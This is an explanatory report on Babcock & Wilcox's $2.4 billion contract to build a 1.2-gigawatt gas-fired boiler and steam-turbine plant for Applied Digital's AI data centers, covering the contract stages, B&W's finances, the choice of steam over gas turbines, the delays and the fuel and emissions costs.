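# The Babcock &amp; Wilcox gas power contract for Applied Digital's AI data centers

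## The companies and how a power station is ordered

Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), an American boiler maker, has a $2.4 billion contract to design and build a 1.2-gigawatt gas-fired power station. The customer is Base Electron, a power company that the team at Applied Digital founded to supply Applied Digital's artificial intelligence (AI) data centers.

Babcock & Wilcox (2025) announced the project on November 4, 2025, under a limited notice to proceed that covered only part of the work. On March 4, 2026, Babcock & Wilcox (2026) announced that it had received full notice to proceed, which is a customer's instruction to carry out the whole contract.

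B&W has made boilers since 1867. A power station boiler burns fuel to turn water into steam, which spins a turbine that drives a generator. The company is based in Akron, Ohio, and says it has more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity installed at utility and industrial plants worldwide. It is easy to confuse with BWX Technologies (BWXT), which makes nuclear reactors for the US Navy, because the two were one company until 2015. The boiler business kept the Babcock & Wilcox name after the split. Babcock & Wilcox's *B&W Awarded $40.3 Million Emission Control Contract by Colorado Springs Utilities*, an announcement from before the split, describes the joint company as a nuclear, fossil and renewable power business run from Charlotte, North Carolina.

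Siemens Energy, a German maker of turbines and grid equipment, will design and supply the plant's steam turbines and generators. The gas burns in B&W's boilers and only steam reaches the turbines, although *Babcock & Wilcox Signs $2.4 Billion Deal to Support Applied Digital* (Funderburk, 2026) called the turbines gas-fired.

Base Electron is a new company whose business is to develop and own power stations for Applied Digital to use. It is legally separate from Applied Digital, which owns about 10% of it, as Applied Digital (2026) reported in July.

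### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

The plant's 1.2 gigawatts (GW), or 1,200 megawatts (MW), is its maximum power, the rate at which it could deliver electricity with all four of its 300 MW units at full output. Energy is power multiplied by time. One unit at full output produces 300 megawatt-hours (MWh) in an hour, and at half output it would take two hours to produce the same amount.

No power station runs at its maximum all year, since the owner has to stop units for maintenance and some will break down. If the plant averaged 90% of full output over the 8,760 hours in a year, the sum would be:

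1,200 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 9.5 million MWh

That is 9.5 terawatt-hours (TWh). The 90% is an assumption that suits a plant whose customers, like data centers, use power day and night. Real output would depend on breakdowns, fuel prices and demand for electricity.

### Applied Digital and its campuses

Applied Digital dates from 2021 and is based in Dallas. It began by housing other companies' cryptocurrency mining machines and still runs two such sites in North Dakota, with 106 MW at Jamestown and 180 MW at Ellendale. Applied Digital's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to May 31, 2026, describes this as a legacy business with a single customer, whose contract had about a year and a half left.

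Applied Digital's main business now resembles a landlord's. It finds land with access to power, puts up buildings designed for dense racks of AI chips, and leases them for about 15 years. It calls these buildings AI Factories. Its tenants are CoreWeave, a New Jersey company that sells AI computing, and two hyperscalers, which are operators of the largest cloud computing networks. Applied Digital does not name the hyperscalers in its table of leases, though Kiowa County Press' *Data center developer looks west, backs power upgrades near Fargo* lists Oracle among the company's largest announced customers.

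| Campus | Location | Tenant | Leased computing load | Expected delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 1 | Ellendale, North Dakota | CoreWeave | 400 MW | Late 2025 to early 2027 |
| Polaris Forge 2 | Near Harwood, North Dakota | First hyperscaler | 200 MW | Late 2026 to early 2027 |
| Polaris Forge 3 | Near Center, North Dakota | Second hyperscaler | 300 MW | Late 2027 to late 2028 |
| Delta Forge 1 | Boyce, Louisiana | Second hyperscaler | 300 MW | Early 2027 to early 2028 |
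| Delta Forge 2 | A southern state, not named | Second hyperscaler | 210 MW | Early 2028 |

"Early" and "late" here mean the first and second halves of a calendar year. The leases total 1,410 MW and about $36 billion of rent over their first terms. They are take-or-pay, so a tenant owes the rent whether or not it uses the space. At the end of July 2026, only 175 MW, about an eighth of the total, was in service, all of it at Ellendale. Applied Digital's revenue for the year to May was $611 million, and its net loss was $249 million.

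The megawatts in the table measure the power drawn by the tenants' computers, which the industry calls critical IT load. A campus needs considerably more, mainly for cooling. Quartz (2026) gave Delta Forge 1 a total of 430 MW for its 300 MW of computing, and Montana-Dakota Utilities (2026), which is to serve Polaris Forge 3, gave the same total for that campus. If the same ratio holds everywhere, the five campuses would need about 2,000 MW, of which the three in North Dakota would need about 1,300 MW. B&W's plant would therefore roughly match the needs of Applied Digital's North Dakota campuses at full build-out. Its 9.5 TWh a year would run about two and a half campuses like Polaris Forge 3 around the clock.

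The North Dakota campuses have other electricity suppliers, so the match in size does not mean they are waiting for the plant. Montana-Dakota Utilities supplies Jamestown and Ellendale, and the Harwood campus would draw on Cass County Electric Cooperative, according to Government Technology. In November 2025, B&W aimed to start the plant in 2028, by which time four of the five campuses should be at least partly open. In its annual report, Applied Digital linked the new generation to its development pipeline, meaning sites it has yet to lease. That pipeline includes more than 3 GW in active development and over 5 GW in earlier discussions. In its July results, the company also described the plant as an advantage for existing campuses.

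### How a developer orders a power station

A developer who wants a power station could hire an engineering firm, buy the boilers and turbines from their makers, and then find a builder to assemble the plant. Under a design-build agreement, one company does all three jobs. The power industry often calls this engineering, procurement and construction, or EPC, the term used in EnergyTech's *Babcock & Wilcox Leads $2.4 Billion Power Plant Project* (2026). The arrangement appeals to customers because a single contractor is responsible for the whole plant, even if a turbine arrives late or does not fit its foundations. The contractor takes on risks that it would not face if it only sold boilers, such as bad weather on the site or a shortage of welders. How much those risks could cost the contractor depends on how far the contract fixes the price.

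Signing an agreement does not usually start all the work. Large turbines and boilers take a long time to make, and a developer may want a place in the factory's queue before it has its loans, permits or even land. It can then issue a limited notice to proceed, which authorizes a defined part of the work, typically early engineering and deposits on the equipment that takes longest to make. This limits what the developer owes if the project goes no further. B&W worked under a limited notice to proceed from November 2025.

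With a full notice to proceed, the customer releases the rest, and the contractor can then place firm orders. B&W announced in March that Siemens Energy had formal clearance to design and supply the turbine sets. A full notice commits the customer to pay for a complete power station, but it does not secure permits, loans or a grid connection, which depend on regulators, lenders and the grid operator. A developer can give full notice before all of these are in place, but whoever is paying then bears most of the risk.

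The finished plant also needs an owner. In much of the United States, that would traditionally be a utility, which serves the homes and businesses of a set area at rates supervised by a state commission. Montana-Dakota Utilities is one, and the North Dakota Public Service Commission regulates its rates. The commission has no say over the rates of cooperatives such as Cass County Electric, or over where data centers may go, as Kiowa County Press noted. Base Electron is an independent power producer, which means it would own power stations and sell their output. Because it has no service area, it has no local customers whose bills would cover its costs and must find buyers for its power.

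It does so through a power supply agreement, a contract in which a customer agrees to buy electricity from a generator on set terms. For an independent producer, this may matter as much as the construction contract, because lenders want to know where the money to repay them will come from. B&W said the plant's electricity would go to Applied Digital's campuses under separate power supply agreements. B&W's job is to build the plant, while Base Electron and its customers agree on the price of the electricity.

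Applied Digital's electric service agreement with Montana-Dakota Utilities shows some of what an electricity contract contains. The North Dakota Public Service Commission's *Order* (2025) concerned an amendment that raised Applied Digital's maximum draw from 225 MW to 350 MW and extended the agreement to August 2030. The amendment also changed the demand charges, which are fees based on a customer's highest rate of use and are added to the price of the energy.

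The agreement for Polaris Forge 3, which the two companies announced in June 2026, differs in that Applied Digital must pay for the energy itself. It can buy that energy on the wholesale market or "through other power supply arrangements". A data center can therefore have a local utility and still get its energy from another supplier. A generator like Base Electron could be that supplier, although Montana-Dakota Utilities did not name one.

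A contractor's backlog is the value of the work it has been hired to do but has not yet done. Suppose a company wins a $2.4 billion contract and completes $400 million of the work in the first year. It has earned $400 million in revenue, and $2 billion remains in its backlog. Investors in construction and equipment companies follow backlog because it gives some indication of future sales. It is a poor guide to profit, since a contractor that has underestimated its costs can lose money on all of the work. Backlog also shrinks if a customer cancels.

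### Why data center developers seek their own generation

Until recently, a data center company would have left all of this to the local utility. That changed because data centers now need more electricity and need it sooner. Applied Digital's annual report cites industry projections that global demand for data center capacity could triple by 2030. The company believes the main constraint on new capacity is getting power and a grid connection ahead of that demand.

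Electricity demand in the United States reached a record in 2025, according to Reuters' *$2.4 Billion Gas-Fired Power Project Approved to Supply AI Data Centers*. Applied Digital also cited a Department of Energy projection that the country will need about 100 GW of new capacity by 2030, roughly half of it because of data centers, and a Boston Consulting Group estimate that data centers could be more than 45 GW short of power by the same year. Applied Digital sells sites with power already attached, so it has an interest in quoting large shortfalls. But the problem is pressing for the company too, because it estimates that it can complete a building of about 150 MW in 14 to 18 months, and the building earns nothing until it has electricity.

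Technology companies are also under political pressure to build their own power plants. In his State of the Union address in February 2026, President Trump called the American grid old and said he was telling them to do so, which he promised would also lower other people's bills. Funderburk attributed the trend partly to worry that households would end up paying for data centers' demands on utilities. In North Dakota, Government Technology reported that other customers of Montana-Dakota Utilities had received refunds because of the Jamestown and Ellendale sites, on the orders of state regulators, but that people also blamed data centers for rising rates in the west of the state.

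Developers can supply "their own" power in two ways. Some put generators beside the data center and wire them straight to it, behind the utility's meter, so that the campus can run with little or no grid power. EnergyTech described the B&W project in much this way, with power going directly to the campuses. But by July, Applied Digital was describing a front-of-the-meter plant in the Dakotas, developed in collaboration with regional utilities. Such a plant feeds the public grid, and the campuses draw their power from the grid elsewhere. This adds to the region's electricity supply, which helps if the region lacks generation, but the plant and the campuses both still need grid connections and cannot skip the queue for them.

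## November 2025: the first agreement for one gigawatt

Applied Digital signed the limited notice to proceed on November 4, 2025. Base Electron became the customer in February 2026, when it signed the design-build agreement that replaced the limited notice, according to Babcock & Wilcox's *Form 8-K* (2026).

Babcock & Wilcox (2025) announced that it would design and install the four units for an Applied Digital campus, which it did not name, in a project worth more than $1.5 billion. B&W aimed to start the plant in 2028 and expected Applied Digital to release the full contract in the first quarter of 2026. It also expected to sign a separate contract to supply parts and services once the plant was running.

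B&W called this one gigawatt of power, although four 300 MW units add up to 1.2 GW. It did not explain the difference, and by March it was describing the same four units as 1.2 GW. Buyers usually compare power stations by cost per kilowatt, so the choice of figure affects how expensive the plant looks. A price of $1.5 billion is $1,500 per kilowatt for 1 GW, but $1,250 for 1.2 GW.

### The work under the limited notice

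When B&W began work under the limited notice, the companies were still settling the plant's exact location, Kenneth Young, B&W's chairman and chief executive, told investors on a November 10 call. B&W was also talking to several steam turbine makers. They had assured it verbally that they could meet the schedule, but it had not yet signed with any of them (Babcock & Wilcox, 2025).

The boilers were further along. Young called them "off-the-shelf", meaning that B&W had already built 300 MW boilers to these designs at several sites. It had the construction drawings, so it needed little engineering before manufacturing.

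In January 2026, B&W chose Siemens Energy to supply the turbines. B&W did not yet have a full contract itself, so it secured the turbine sets by giving Siemens Energy a limited notice too. According to Barchart's *Babcock & Wilcox Selects Siemens Energy to Supply Steam Turbine Generator Sets*, B&W said this would enable it to deliver power by the end of 2028.

B&W disclosed little about what it would earn in the meantime. In Babcock & Wilcox's *Form 10-Q* (2025), its quarterly report to regulators, the note on the agreement puts no value on the limited work. The only payment it mentions is $2 million from Applied Digital for 500,000 new B&W shares, which came with a warrant to buy more. In December, the companies corrected an error in the section of their letter agreement that covered this sale. The correction, Babcock & Wilcox's *Amendment to Letter Agreement* (2026), gives the price as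 $2,000,000, or $4 a share.

That money bought a stake in B&W and did not pay for work on the plant. Young said B&W usually collects enough from a customer at the start of a project to cover the deposits its suppliers demand. He expected the same here, but the companies had not yet agreed on the timing of payments.

### B&W's finances when it signed

B&W could not have paid such deposits itself for long. At the end of September 2025 it had $201.1 million in cash, but only $24.4 million was free to spend. Most of the rest was restricted, including $68.9 million held as collateral for letters of credit, the bank guarantees that contractors give their customers.

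B&W's total debt was $416.4 million, and its liabilities exceeded its assets by $232 million. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $149.0 million and an operating profit of $6.5 million, which was less than its interest expense of $8.5 million. It still reported a net profit of $35.1 million for the quarter, but only because it sold a subsidiary, Diamond Power, at a gain of $53.2 million. Over the first nine months of the year, its operations used $65.9 million in cash.

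In the quarterly report, B&W said that its past losses, debt costs and cash deficits raised "substantial doubt" about its ability to continue as a going concern, that is, to keep paying its debts as they fall due. Management concluded that steps it had already taken, such as selling businesses and shares and refinancing debt, would probably fund the company for the next twelve months. It was also considering suspending the dividend on its preferred stock.

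The most urgent debt was the bonds due in February 2026, which stood at $98.2 million on the September balance sheet. B&W redeemed $70 million of them at the start of October. On November 4, the day it announced the Applied Digital project, it gave notice that it would redeem the last $26 million in December. Babcock & Wilcox (2026) confirmed that the company had redeemed them all by the end of 2025. Another $90 million or so of bonds was due in December 2026. If B&W did not repay or refinance those by November 30, 2026, its main bank credit agreement would end that day, about seven weeks early.

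Babcock & Wilcox (2025) reported a backlog of $393.5 million in its third-quarter results, 56% more than a year earlier. None of it came from Applied Digital. B&W generally counts a project in its backlog only when the customer has authorized the work in writing and committed to pay for it.

On the same day as the limited notice, B&W arranged to sell up to $200 million of new shares on the stock market. It began selling on November 5 and within two days had raised $67.5 million, about $50 million of it from a single institutional investor (Babcock & Wilcox, 2025). It had raised $32.5 million this way in the first nine months of 2025. Young said the result showed investors' confidence in B&W's direction, particularly in data centers. The company announced on November 7 that it was pausing the sales, then told investors on November 10 that it would resume them.

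On that call, Cameron Frymyer, the chief financial officer, presented a lighter debt burden. He put total debt at $379.3 million, partly because he counted the bonds due in 2030 at $121 million rather than the $144.6 million on the balance sheet. He then subtracted all of B&W's cash, including restricted cash, and $65 million raised from the new shares to get net debt of $113.2 million. The share sale did improve B&W's position, but much of the cash he subtracted was not available to spend.

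### The size of the project

The $1.5 billion order was enormous for a company in this condition. The table compares it with B&W's figures, including its reported full-year revenue for 2024.

| B&W's figure | Amount | The $1.5 billion project as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $149.0 million | 10 times |
| Revenue, full year 2024 | $581.0 million | 2.6 times |
| Backlog, September 30, 2025 | $393.5 million | 3.8 times |
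| Total debt, September 30, 2025 | $416.4 million | 3.6 times |
| Total assets, September 30, 2025 | $657.9 million | 2.3 times |

The project also differed from much of B&W's work. Parts were the company's largest source of revenue, bringing in $200 million of its $449 million in the first nine months of 2025. Construction brought in $116 million and other projects $133 million, spread over many customers. The new plant would concentrate several years' worth of such work on one site and one customer.

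Young told investors he guessed that B&W would record 10% to 15% of the project's value as revenue in 2026, or $150 million to $225 million, and most of the rest in 2027 and 2028. If the remainder fell evenly across those two years, the project would bring in about $640 million to $675 million in each, more than the whole company's 2025 revenue of $587.7 million.

B&W left the project out of its 2026 target for adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and various one-off items. The target was $70 million to $85 million from its existing business alone. Young described anything from data centers as "complete upside" to that range.

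### Price, risk and margin

The November 10 call had time for questions from only three analysts. Two of them worked for Craig-Hallum and Lake Street, which B&W had hired to help sell its shares. Young said B&W had been talking to several data center developers before it announced the Applied Digital agreement, but he did not say how that agreement came about.

Brent Thielman of the investment bank D.A. Davidson asked whether the whole $1.5 billion was for B&W's own work. Young said it was, and that it covered the boilers, steam turbines and construction. He added that the plant would need other elements and that the total could rise, depending on how much of the job B&W took on. The figure was therefore an early estimate, made before the companies had settled the plant's scope. The contract they signed in February was for up to $2.4 billion.

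Thielman also asked whether B&W would work for a fixed price and so absorb any cost overruns. Young said the companies were still working out how to share the risk and that the turbine makers and other manufacturers would carry part of it. He argued that the main protection was the technology, because B&W had built these boilers many times and knew how they performed and how long they took to make. He said this made the project unlike any other large one in the company's history.

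A familiar design reduces the risk that the equipment will not work, but it offers less protection against construction risks, and B&W did not yet have a final site. The company had recently lost money on project work. It attributed its earlier operating losses mainly to its solar construction company and to Vølund, a Danish subsidiary that it sold in April 2025. In the first nine months of 2025, the solar business had revenue of $12.1 million and spent $24.1 million on operations, because its remaining projects cost more to finish than B&W had expected.

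Aaron Spychalla of Craig-Hallum asked about the profit margin on the Applied Digital project, but Young gave no figure and explained only when B&W would record the profit. B&W uses percentage-of-completion accounting, in which a contractor that has spent a tenth of a project's expected cost records a tenth of its revenue. If the expected cost later rises, the contractor will have recorded too much profit.

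B&W's executives concluded at the time that the company's disclosure controls were ineffective, because it had not yet fixed weaknesses it had reported earlier. They planned to strengthen controls in areas including contract accounting, but maintained that the financial statements were sound.

### Other data center work and Denham Capital

Management presented the project as the first of several. In its third-quarter results, B&W reported a pipeline of more than $10 billion, including more than $3 billion in data center work. On the call less than a week later, Young put the total at $10 billion to $12 billion and the data center portion at $3 billion to $5 billion.

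A pipeline is much less certain than a backlog, since B&W defines it as potential revenue that is not yet under contract but is reasonably likely to be. Applied Digital's project may have accounted for about half of the original $3 billion. Spychalla assumed the additional opportunities had been worth about $1.5 billion the week before, and Young did not correct him.

Some of the other prospects would also use gas-fired boilers and steam turbines. Young said they ranged from about half a gigawatt to 2 GW, and he hoped to announce a couple of them within the next year. He was confident that B&W's factories and its manufacturing partners abroad could make enough boilers. The turbine supply was less certain because B&W was still trying to reserve capacity with manufacturers.

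Most of the rest of the increase came from a partnership that B&W formed with Denham Capital, a private equity firm, in the third quarter of 2025. The two planned to convert coal plants in North America and Europe to natural gas to power data centers. A conversion can be quicker and cheaper than a new plant because it can reuse much of the boiler, the steam turbine and the grid connection.

The work with Denham was closer to B&W's normal business than the Applied Digital project. B&W was already converting coal boilers to gas for other customers, and that work had added $7.5 million to third-quarter revenue compared with a year earlier. Young said B&W and Denham were working on a number of locations, but he did not name a plant or announce a contract.

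B&W was more cautious in its quarterly report. It added a warning about data centers to its list of risks, saying that demand was hard to predict and might not last, and that pursuing the work could require significant capital.

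## Why boilers and steam turbines instead of gas turbines

Most new gas-fired power stations burn their fuel in gas turbines. Applied Digital chose boilers and steam turbines, an older design that is usually less efficient than a modern combined-cycle plant, and gave speed as its main reason. In Babcock & Wilcox's November 2025 announcement, Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, said the company had evaluated simple-cycle gas turbines and that B&W's equipment was about as efficient and quicker to deploy.

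### How one unit makes electricity

A unit starts with a furnace, a steel chamber several stories high with water-filled tubes for walls. Burners blow in natural gas and air, and the flame boils the water in the tubes. The steam then passes through more tubes hanging in the hot exhaust and gets hotter. In boilers of about this size, the steam typically leaves at around 540°C (1,000°F) and more than 150 times atmospheric pressure.

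Pipes carry the steam to the turbine, a long shaft with rows of blades. The steam expands and cools as it pushes past the blades, and the spinning shaft turns the generator. A transformer then raises the voltage so the electricity can travel long distances without heavy losses.

The used steam flows into a condenser, where cooling water or air turns it back into liquid. The liquid takes up much less room than the steam, so a near vacuum forms, and this lets the turbine get more work out of the incoming steam. Pumps return the water to the boiler. The cooling system releases the heat to the air, through cooling towers or fans, or to a river or lake.

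This lost heat is the main drawback of the design. A plant's heat rate is the fuel energy it burns per kilowatt-hour of electricity, which American engineers give in British thermal units (Btu). One kilowatt-hour is 3,412 Btu, so:

efficiency = 3,412 ÷ heat rate

B&W has not given a heat rate in its announcements of the project. A reasonable illustrative figure for a gas-fired steam unit is 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, which is an efficiency of 34%. At that efficiency, one 300 MW unit would burn gas at a rate of about 880 MW. If the boiler captured 85% of that heat, about 130 MW would escape, mostly up the chimney. After 300 MW became electricity, about 450 MW would remain, and the condenser would have to remove most of it.

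Hotter steam at higher pressure would waste less energy. B&W sells boilers that produce it, but in a larger size. Its sales page, *FastPower℠ for Data Centers & Industrial Applications*, lists the 300 MW boilers as "high-efficiency" and the 600 MW boilers as "super-high efficiency", with the most advanced steam conditions on the market.

### Simple-cycle and combined-cycle plants

Like a jet engine, a gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot exhaust to drive the blades, without making steam. The "gas" in the name refers to this exhaust, so a power station can burn natural gas without having a gas turbine. In a simple-cycle plant, the exhaust leaves through the chimney at several hundred degrees Celsius, carrying away much of the fuel's energy.

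A combined-cycle plant sends that exhaust through a heat recovery steam generator, a boiler that runs mainly on the turbine's waste heat. The steam drives a second turbine, which typically adds about 50% more electricity for little or no extra fuel. Basin Electric, a power cooperative, is building one of these plants, Bison Generation Station, in northwestern North Dakota. The main equipment in each of its two units is a gas turbine, a heat recovery steam generator, a steam turbine and an air-cooled condenser, according to a filing with the North Dakota Public Service Commission.

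When Babcock & Wilcox (2026) announced its choice of turbine supplier in January, it described a gas-fired boiler that makes steam for a steam turbine. Power Magazine's *Babcock & Wilcox Will Deliver 1.2 GW of Gas-Fired Capacity* and Modern Power Systems also described the equipment correctly. Some trade reports have mistakenly called the plant combined-cycle. A combined-cycle plant recovers exhaust heat from a gas turbine, and B&W's plant has no gas turbine.

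The mix-up may come from another B&W product, the "enhanced combined cycle", in which a customer starts with boilers and steam turbines and adds gas turbines when they become available. The boilers can then use the gas turbines' exhaust heat as well as their own burners. Babcock & Wilcox (2026) told investors in August that it was discussing such a project with one or two other customers. The project would start with twenty 50 MW steam units, and the gas turbines would later double its output to 2 GW. Kenneth Young said the combination would have a heat rate not much worse than a combined-cycle plant's. That comparison does not apply to Base Electron's plant, which has larger boilers and no gas turbines in its announced design.

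The table compares the three types, using typical or illustrative figures.

| | Simple-cycle | Boiler and steam turbine | Combined-cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the generators | Gas turbine | Steam turbine | Both |
| Heat rate (Btu per kWh) | 9,000 to 11,000 | 10,000 | 6,500 |
| Efficiency | 31% to 38% | 34% | 52% |
| Carbon dioxide (kg per MWh) | 480 to 580 | 530 | 345 |
| Steam to condense | None | From all of the output | From about a third of the output |
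| Start from cold | Under an hour | Half a day or more | Several hours |

Cummins's efficiency claim is therefore plausible, but it depends on the comparison he chose. Utilities mostly use simple-cycle plants for short periods of high demand, when fuel use matters less than a low purchase price and a quick start. A combined-cycle plant is the more natural comparison for a plant that runs day and night, as data centers require.

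### B&W's case for steam

B&W's best argument for boilers and steam turbines is that developers can get them. Three manufacturers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, dominate the market for large gas turbines. Babcock & Wilcox (2025) told investors in November that many more companies make steam turbines. B&W reserved twenty 50 MW steam turbines in 2026 and expects Siemens Energy to deliver the first sets in 12 to 14 months.

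The boilers could also save time. Babcock & Wilcox (2026) told investors in March that reusing its existing 300 MW design could shorten a standard delivery schedule by up to a year. By then, factories in several countries were making parts for the boilers, and Siemens Energy had begun building the turbines.

B&W has made bolder claims about speed for other projects. On its sales page, B&W offers power in as little as 18 months, but describes a set of 50 MW boilers as the quickest option. In August, while discussing the enhanced combined-cycle projects, Young said B&W could provide power three to five years sooner than a gas turbine. For the Applied Digital plant, B&W originally promised power by the end of 2028, about three years after the first agreement.

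The other argument is reliability. Young argued in August that steam turbines break down less often than gas turbines, and that when the gas turbine in a combined-cycle plant stops, the steam turbine loses its heat supply and stops too. This is true of a plant with one gas turbine and one steam turbine, but a plant with two such pairs, like Bison, would keep half its output if one gas turbine stopped.

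Base Electron's plant would keep three quarters of its output if one of its four units failed. If each unit were out of service 10% of the time and outages were independent, all four would be available about 66% of the time and at least three about 95%. Under the same assumptions, a plant with two larger units would have full output more often, 81% of the time, but it would have no output 1% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the four-unit plant.

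These odds do not include failures that stop all the units at once, such as a break in a shared gas pipeline or transmission line. The plant has no spare unit, since it needs all four to produce 1.2 GW. B&W's small modular package includes a spare, with five 50 MW units for a 200 MW load. Base Electron could get similar protection by promising customers only 900 MW, or buy replacement power from the grid during outages.

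B&W also says that steam equipment costs less to maintain than standalone gas turbines, but its sales page gives no figures. If the two use about the same amount of fuel, any saving on maintenance would favor steam. A steam plant burns more gas than a combined-cycle plant, so there the saving would have to exceed the cost of the extra gas.

### Has steam proved faster?

By November 2026, the plant was about two years behind its original schedule. Tyler Hamman, a vice president of Base Electron, told a business group that the company hoped to break ground in spring 2027 and that the plant could start operating in the second half of 2030, according to Minot Daily News' *Energy company to fuel data center* (2026).

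Nearby combined-cycle projects have similar completion dates. Basin Electric announced Bison in January 2025, and Power Magazine reported that the plant's first unit should be ready in 2029 and the second in 2030. The utility Ameren Missouri applied in July 2026 to build the West Alton Energy Center, which it expects to open in 2031, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Ameren Files for 2,100 MW Gas Plant in MO* (2026).

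| Plant | Type | Capacity | Starting point | Expected in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base Electron's plant | Boilers and steam turbines | 1,200 MW | Announced November 2025 | Second half of 2030 |
| Bison, North Dakota | Combined-cycle | 1,490 MW | Announced January 2025 | 2029 and 2030 |
| West Alton, Missouri | Combined-cycle | 2,100 MW | Applied July 2026 | 2031 |

All three projects take roughly four to six years from the date in the table to full operation. If steam were three to five years faster here, a gas turbine plant announced at the same time as Base Electron's would not start until 2033 or later. Ameren applied eight months after B&W's announcement and still expects to open its plant in 2031.

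The comparison is rough, because utilities often plan a plant and reserve its turbines long before they announce it. Ameren also has a head start on the grid connection, since it plans to build beside one of its coal plants and reuse the transmission equipment there. A developer without a reservation might wait much longer for a gas turbine. But the two utilities' dates show that a gas turbine plant can still open at about the same time as Base Electron's.

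B&W expected in March to begin work at the site in 2026, but Young said in August that most of that work would begin in early 2027. The equipment does not seem to have caused the delay, since he also said manufacturing was ahead of expectations. B&W did not begin site work in 2026 because Base Electron was still working on its county permit in November and had not yet filed for state permits.

But late permits cannot easily explain the whole two years, because B&W had always planned to do most of the construction in 2027 and 2028. The new date implies that construction will take longer than B&W first expected, or that the finished plant will have to wait for something else, such as fuel or a grid connection.

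Steam equipment may shorten the wait for a factory slot, but it requires a lot of work on site. Workers have to assemble a large boiler from many sections and weld its high-pressure tubes, whereas a gas turbine arrives largely complete. B&W said in August that a shortage of skilled workers had raised its costs on another project. It was recruiting and training welders with the unions before work began for Base Electron. The boilers and steam turbines account for just over $430 million of the $2.4 billion contract, so most of the money goes to other equipment and construction.

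The plant also needs large transformers, as any power station of its size does. These have been in short supply in the United States, and choosing steam does not shorten the wait for them.

A quick delivery helps only if the site is ready to receive the equipment. If Base Electron had ordered gas turbines in November 2025 and waited four years for them, they would have arrived in late 2029. By then, workers could have finished most of the rest of the plant. If installation and testing took another 12 to 18 months, the plant would have started between late 2030 and mid-2031. On the steam plant's current schedule, choosing boilers would save less than a year, though it would save more if the wait for gas turbines were longer than four years.

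B&W may have a stronger case on price. Basin Electric, in *Bison Generation Station*, puts the cost of that plant at nearly $4 billion. Roush (2026), in *Evergy's $4 billion Buchanan Bluffs gas plant plan*, reported the same price for a 1,420 MW gas plant in Missouri. That is $2,700 to $2,800 per kilowatt for the two plants, compared with $2,000 for B&W's contract, which may exclude items that the utilities included.

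### The cost of the extra gas

With the illustrative heat rates, the steam plant burns 3,500 Btu more per kilowatt-hour than a combined-cycle plant, or 3.5 million Btu more per megawatt-hour. At a gas price of $3 per million Btu, the extra fuel costs:

3.5 × $3 = $10.50 per MWh

Over a year at 90% of full output, that comes to:

9.46 million MWh × $10.50 ≈ $99 million a year

The plant's fuel would cost about $284 million a year, compared with $184 million for a combined-cycle plant of the same size. The difference would be about $66 million a year with gas at $2 and $166 million at $5. Young told investors in March that rising gas prices were making coal more attractive to utilities. This helps B&W sell parts for coal plants, but higher gas prices would make Base Electron's electricity more expensive.

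A lower construction price could offset some of this. If the whole difference in cost per kilowatt between B&W's contract and Bison were a real saving, it would come to about $820 million for a 1.2 GW plant. That would pay for roughly eight years of extra gas at $3, ignoring interest.

The heat rate could also affect how often the plant runs. It would feed the public grid, whose operators generally call first on the plants that cost least to run. With gas at $3, the steam plant would use $30 of fuel per megawatt-hour, against $19.50 for a combined-cycle plant. When demand was low, buying electricity for its customers could cost Base Electron less than generating it. The plant would then burn less gas, but its construction cost would be spread over fewer megawatt-hours.

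At full output, the plant's daily fuel use would be:

1,200 MW × 24 hours × 10 million Btu per MWh = 288,000 million Btu

That is roughly 280 million cubic feet of gas a day. A combined-cycle plant of the same size would need about 180 million, so choosing steam also requires more pipeline capacity.

Burning a million Btu of natural gas releases about 53 kg of carbon dioxide. At 90% output, the plant would emit about 5.0 million metric tons a year, compared with 3.3 million for a combined-cycle plant. These figures exclude methane that leaks from wells and pipelines. Leakage would also rise with the amount of gas burned. B&W says it can add carbon capture to its boilers later, but the capture equipment would use energy and leave less electricity to sell.

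### Air pollution, water and changes in demand

Nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, form when a hot flame makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air react. Both boilers and gas turbines can limit them with burners that keep the flame cooler. Plants can remove much of the rest by injecting ammonia into the exhaust and passing the mixture over a catalyst. If a steam plant and a combined-cycle plant emitted the same amount per unit of fuel, the steam plant would emit about 54% more per megawatt-hour because it burns that much more gas.

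Permit limits for boilers and gas turbines are hard to compare directly because regulators usually adjust a boiler's readings to 3% oxygen in the exhaust and a gas turbine's to 15%, to account for the extra air that passes through a turbine. A limit of 5 parts per million therefore allows a gas turbine to emit about three times as much per unit of fuel as a boiler.

Steam has a clearer disadvantage in cooling. For each megawatt-hour of electricity, the steam plant's condensers would remove about three times as much heat as those of a combined-cycle plant. If Base Electron used cooling towers and evaporation carried away all the heat, the plant would lose about 17 million gallons of water a day at full output. Air-cooled condensers like Bison's would avoid nearly all of this loss, but their fans use electricity, and the condensers cool less well on hot days, which reduces the turbines' output.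 A simple-cycle plant has no steam to condense and needs little water.

A steam unit also starts slowly. Operators have to warm the thick metal of the boiler and turbine gradually, because uneven heating can crack or warp it. The slow start matters little while a plant runs around the clock, but after a breakdown, a unit that has cooled may need many hours to return to full output. A simple-cycle gas turbine could do so in less than one hour.

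Tobias Panse, who runs Siemens Energy's steam turbine business, said in January that the design suited the "continuous demand profile" of AI data centers. The centers' power demand is fairly steady from day to night but can be erratic from one second to the next. Thousands of chips training one AI model work in step, and they may all pause at once to exchange results or save progress. A large campus's demand can then drop by tens of megawatts in a second or less and jump back just as fast.

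A boiler cannot change its fire quickly enough to follow swings in demand within a second. If each unit could adjust its output by 3% a minute, the whole plant's output could rise or fall by 36 MW a minute. Gas turbines can usually adjust faster, but they are still too slow. The heavy spinning rotors of any large turbine and generator smooth out some of the swings. Data centers can smooth out more with batteries, or with software that keeps the chips busy during pauses. Because Base Electron's plant would feed the grid, other power stations would help absorb the remaining swings, whereas an isolated campus with its own steam plant would have to handle them alone.

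### When earlier power is worth the extra gas

Electricity costs a data center developer little compared with the rent it makes possible. Applied Digital's $36 billion of leases average about $1.7 million a year per megawatt of computing. If its campuses need 430 MW of power for every 300 MW of computing, B&W's plant could support about 840 MW of computing and $1.4 billion a year in rent.

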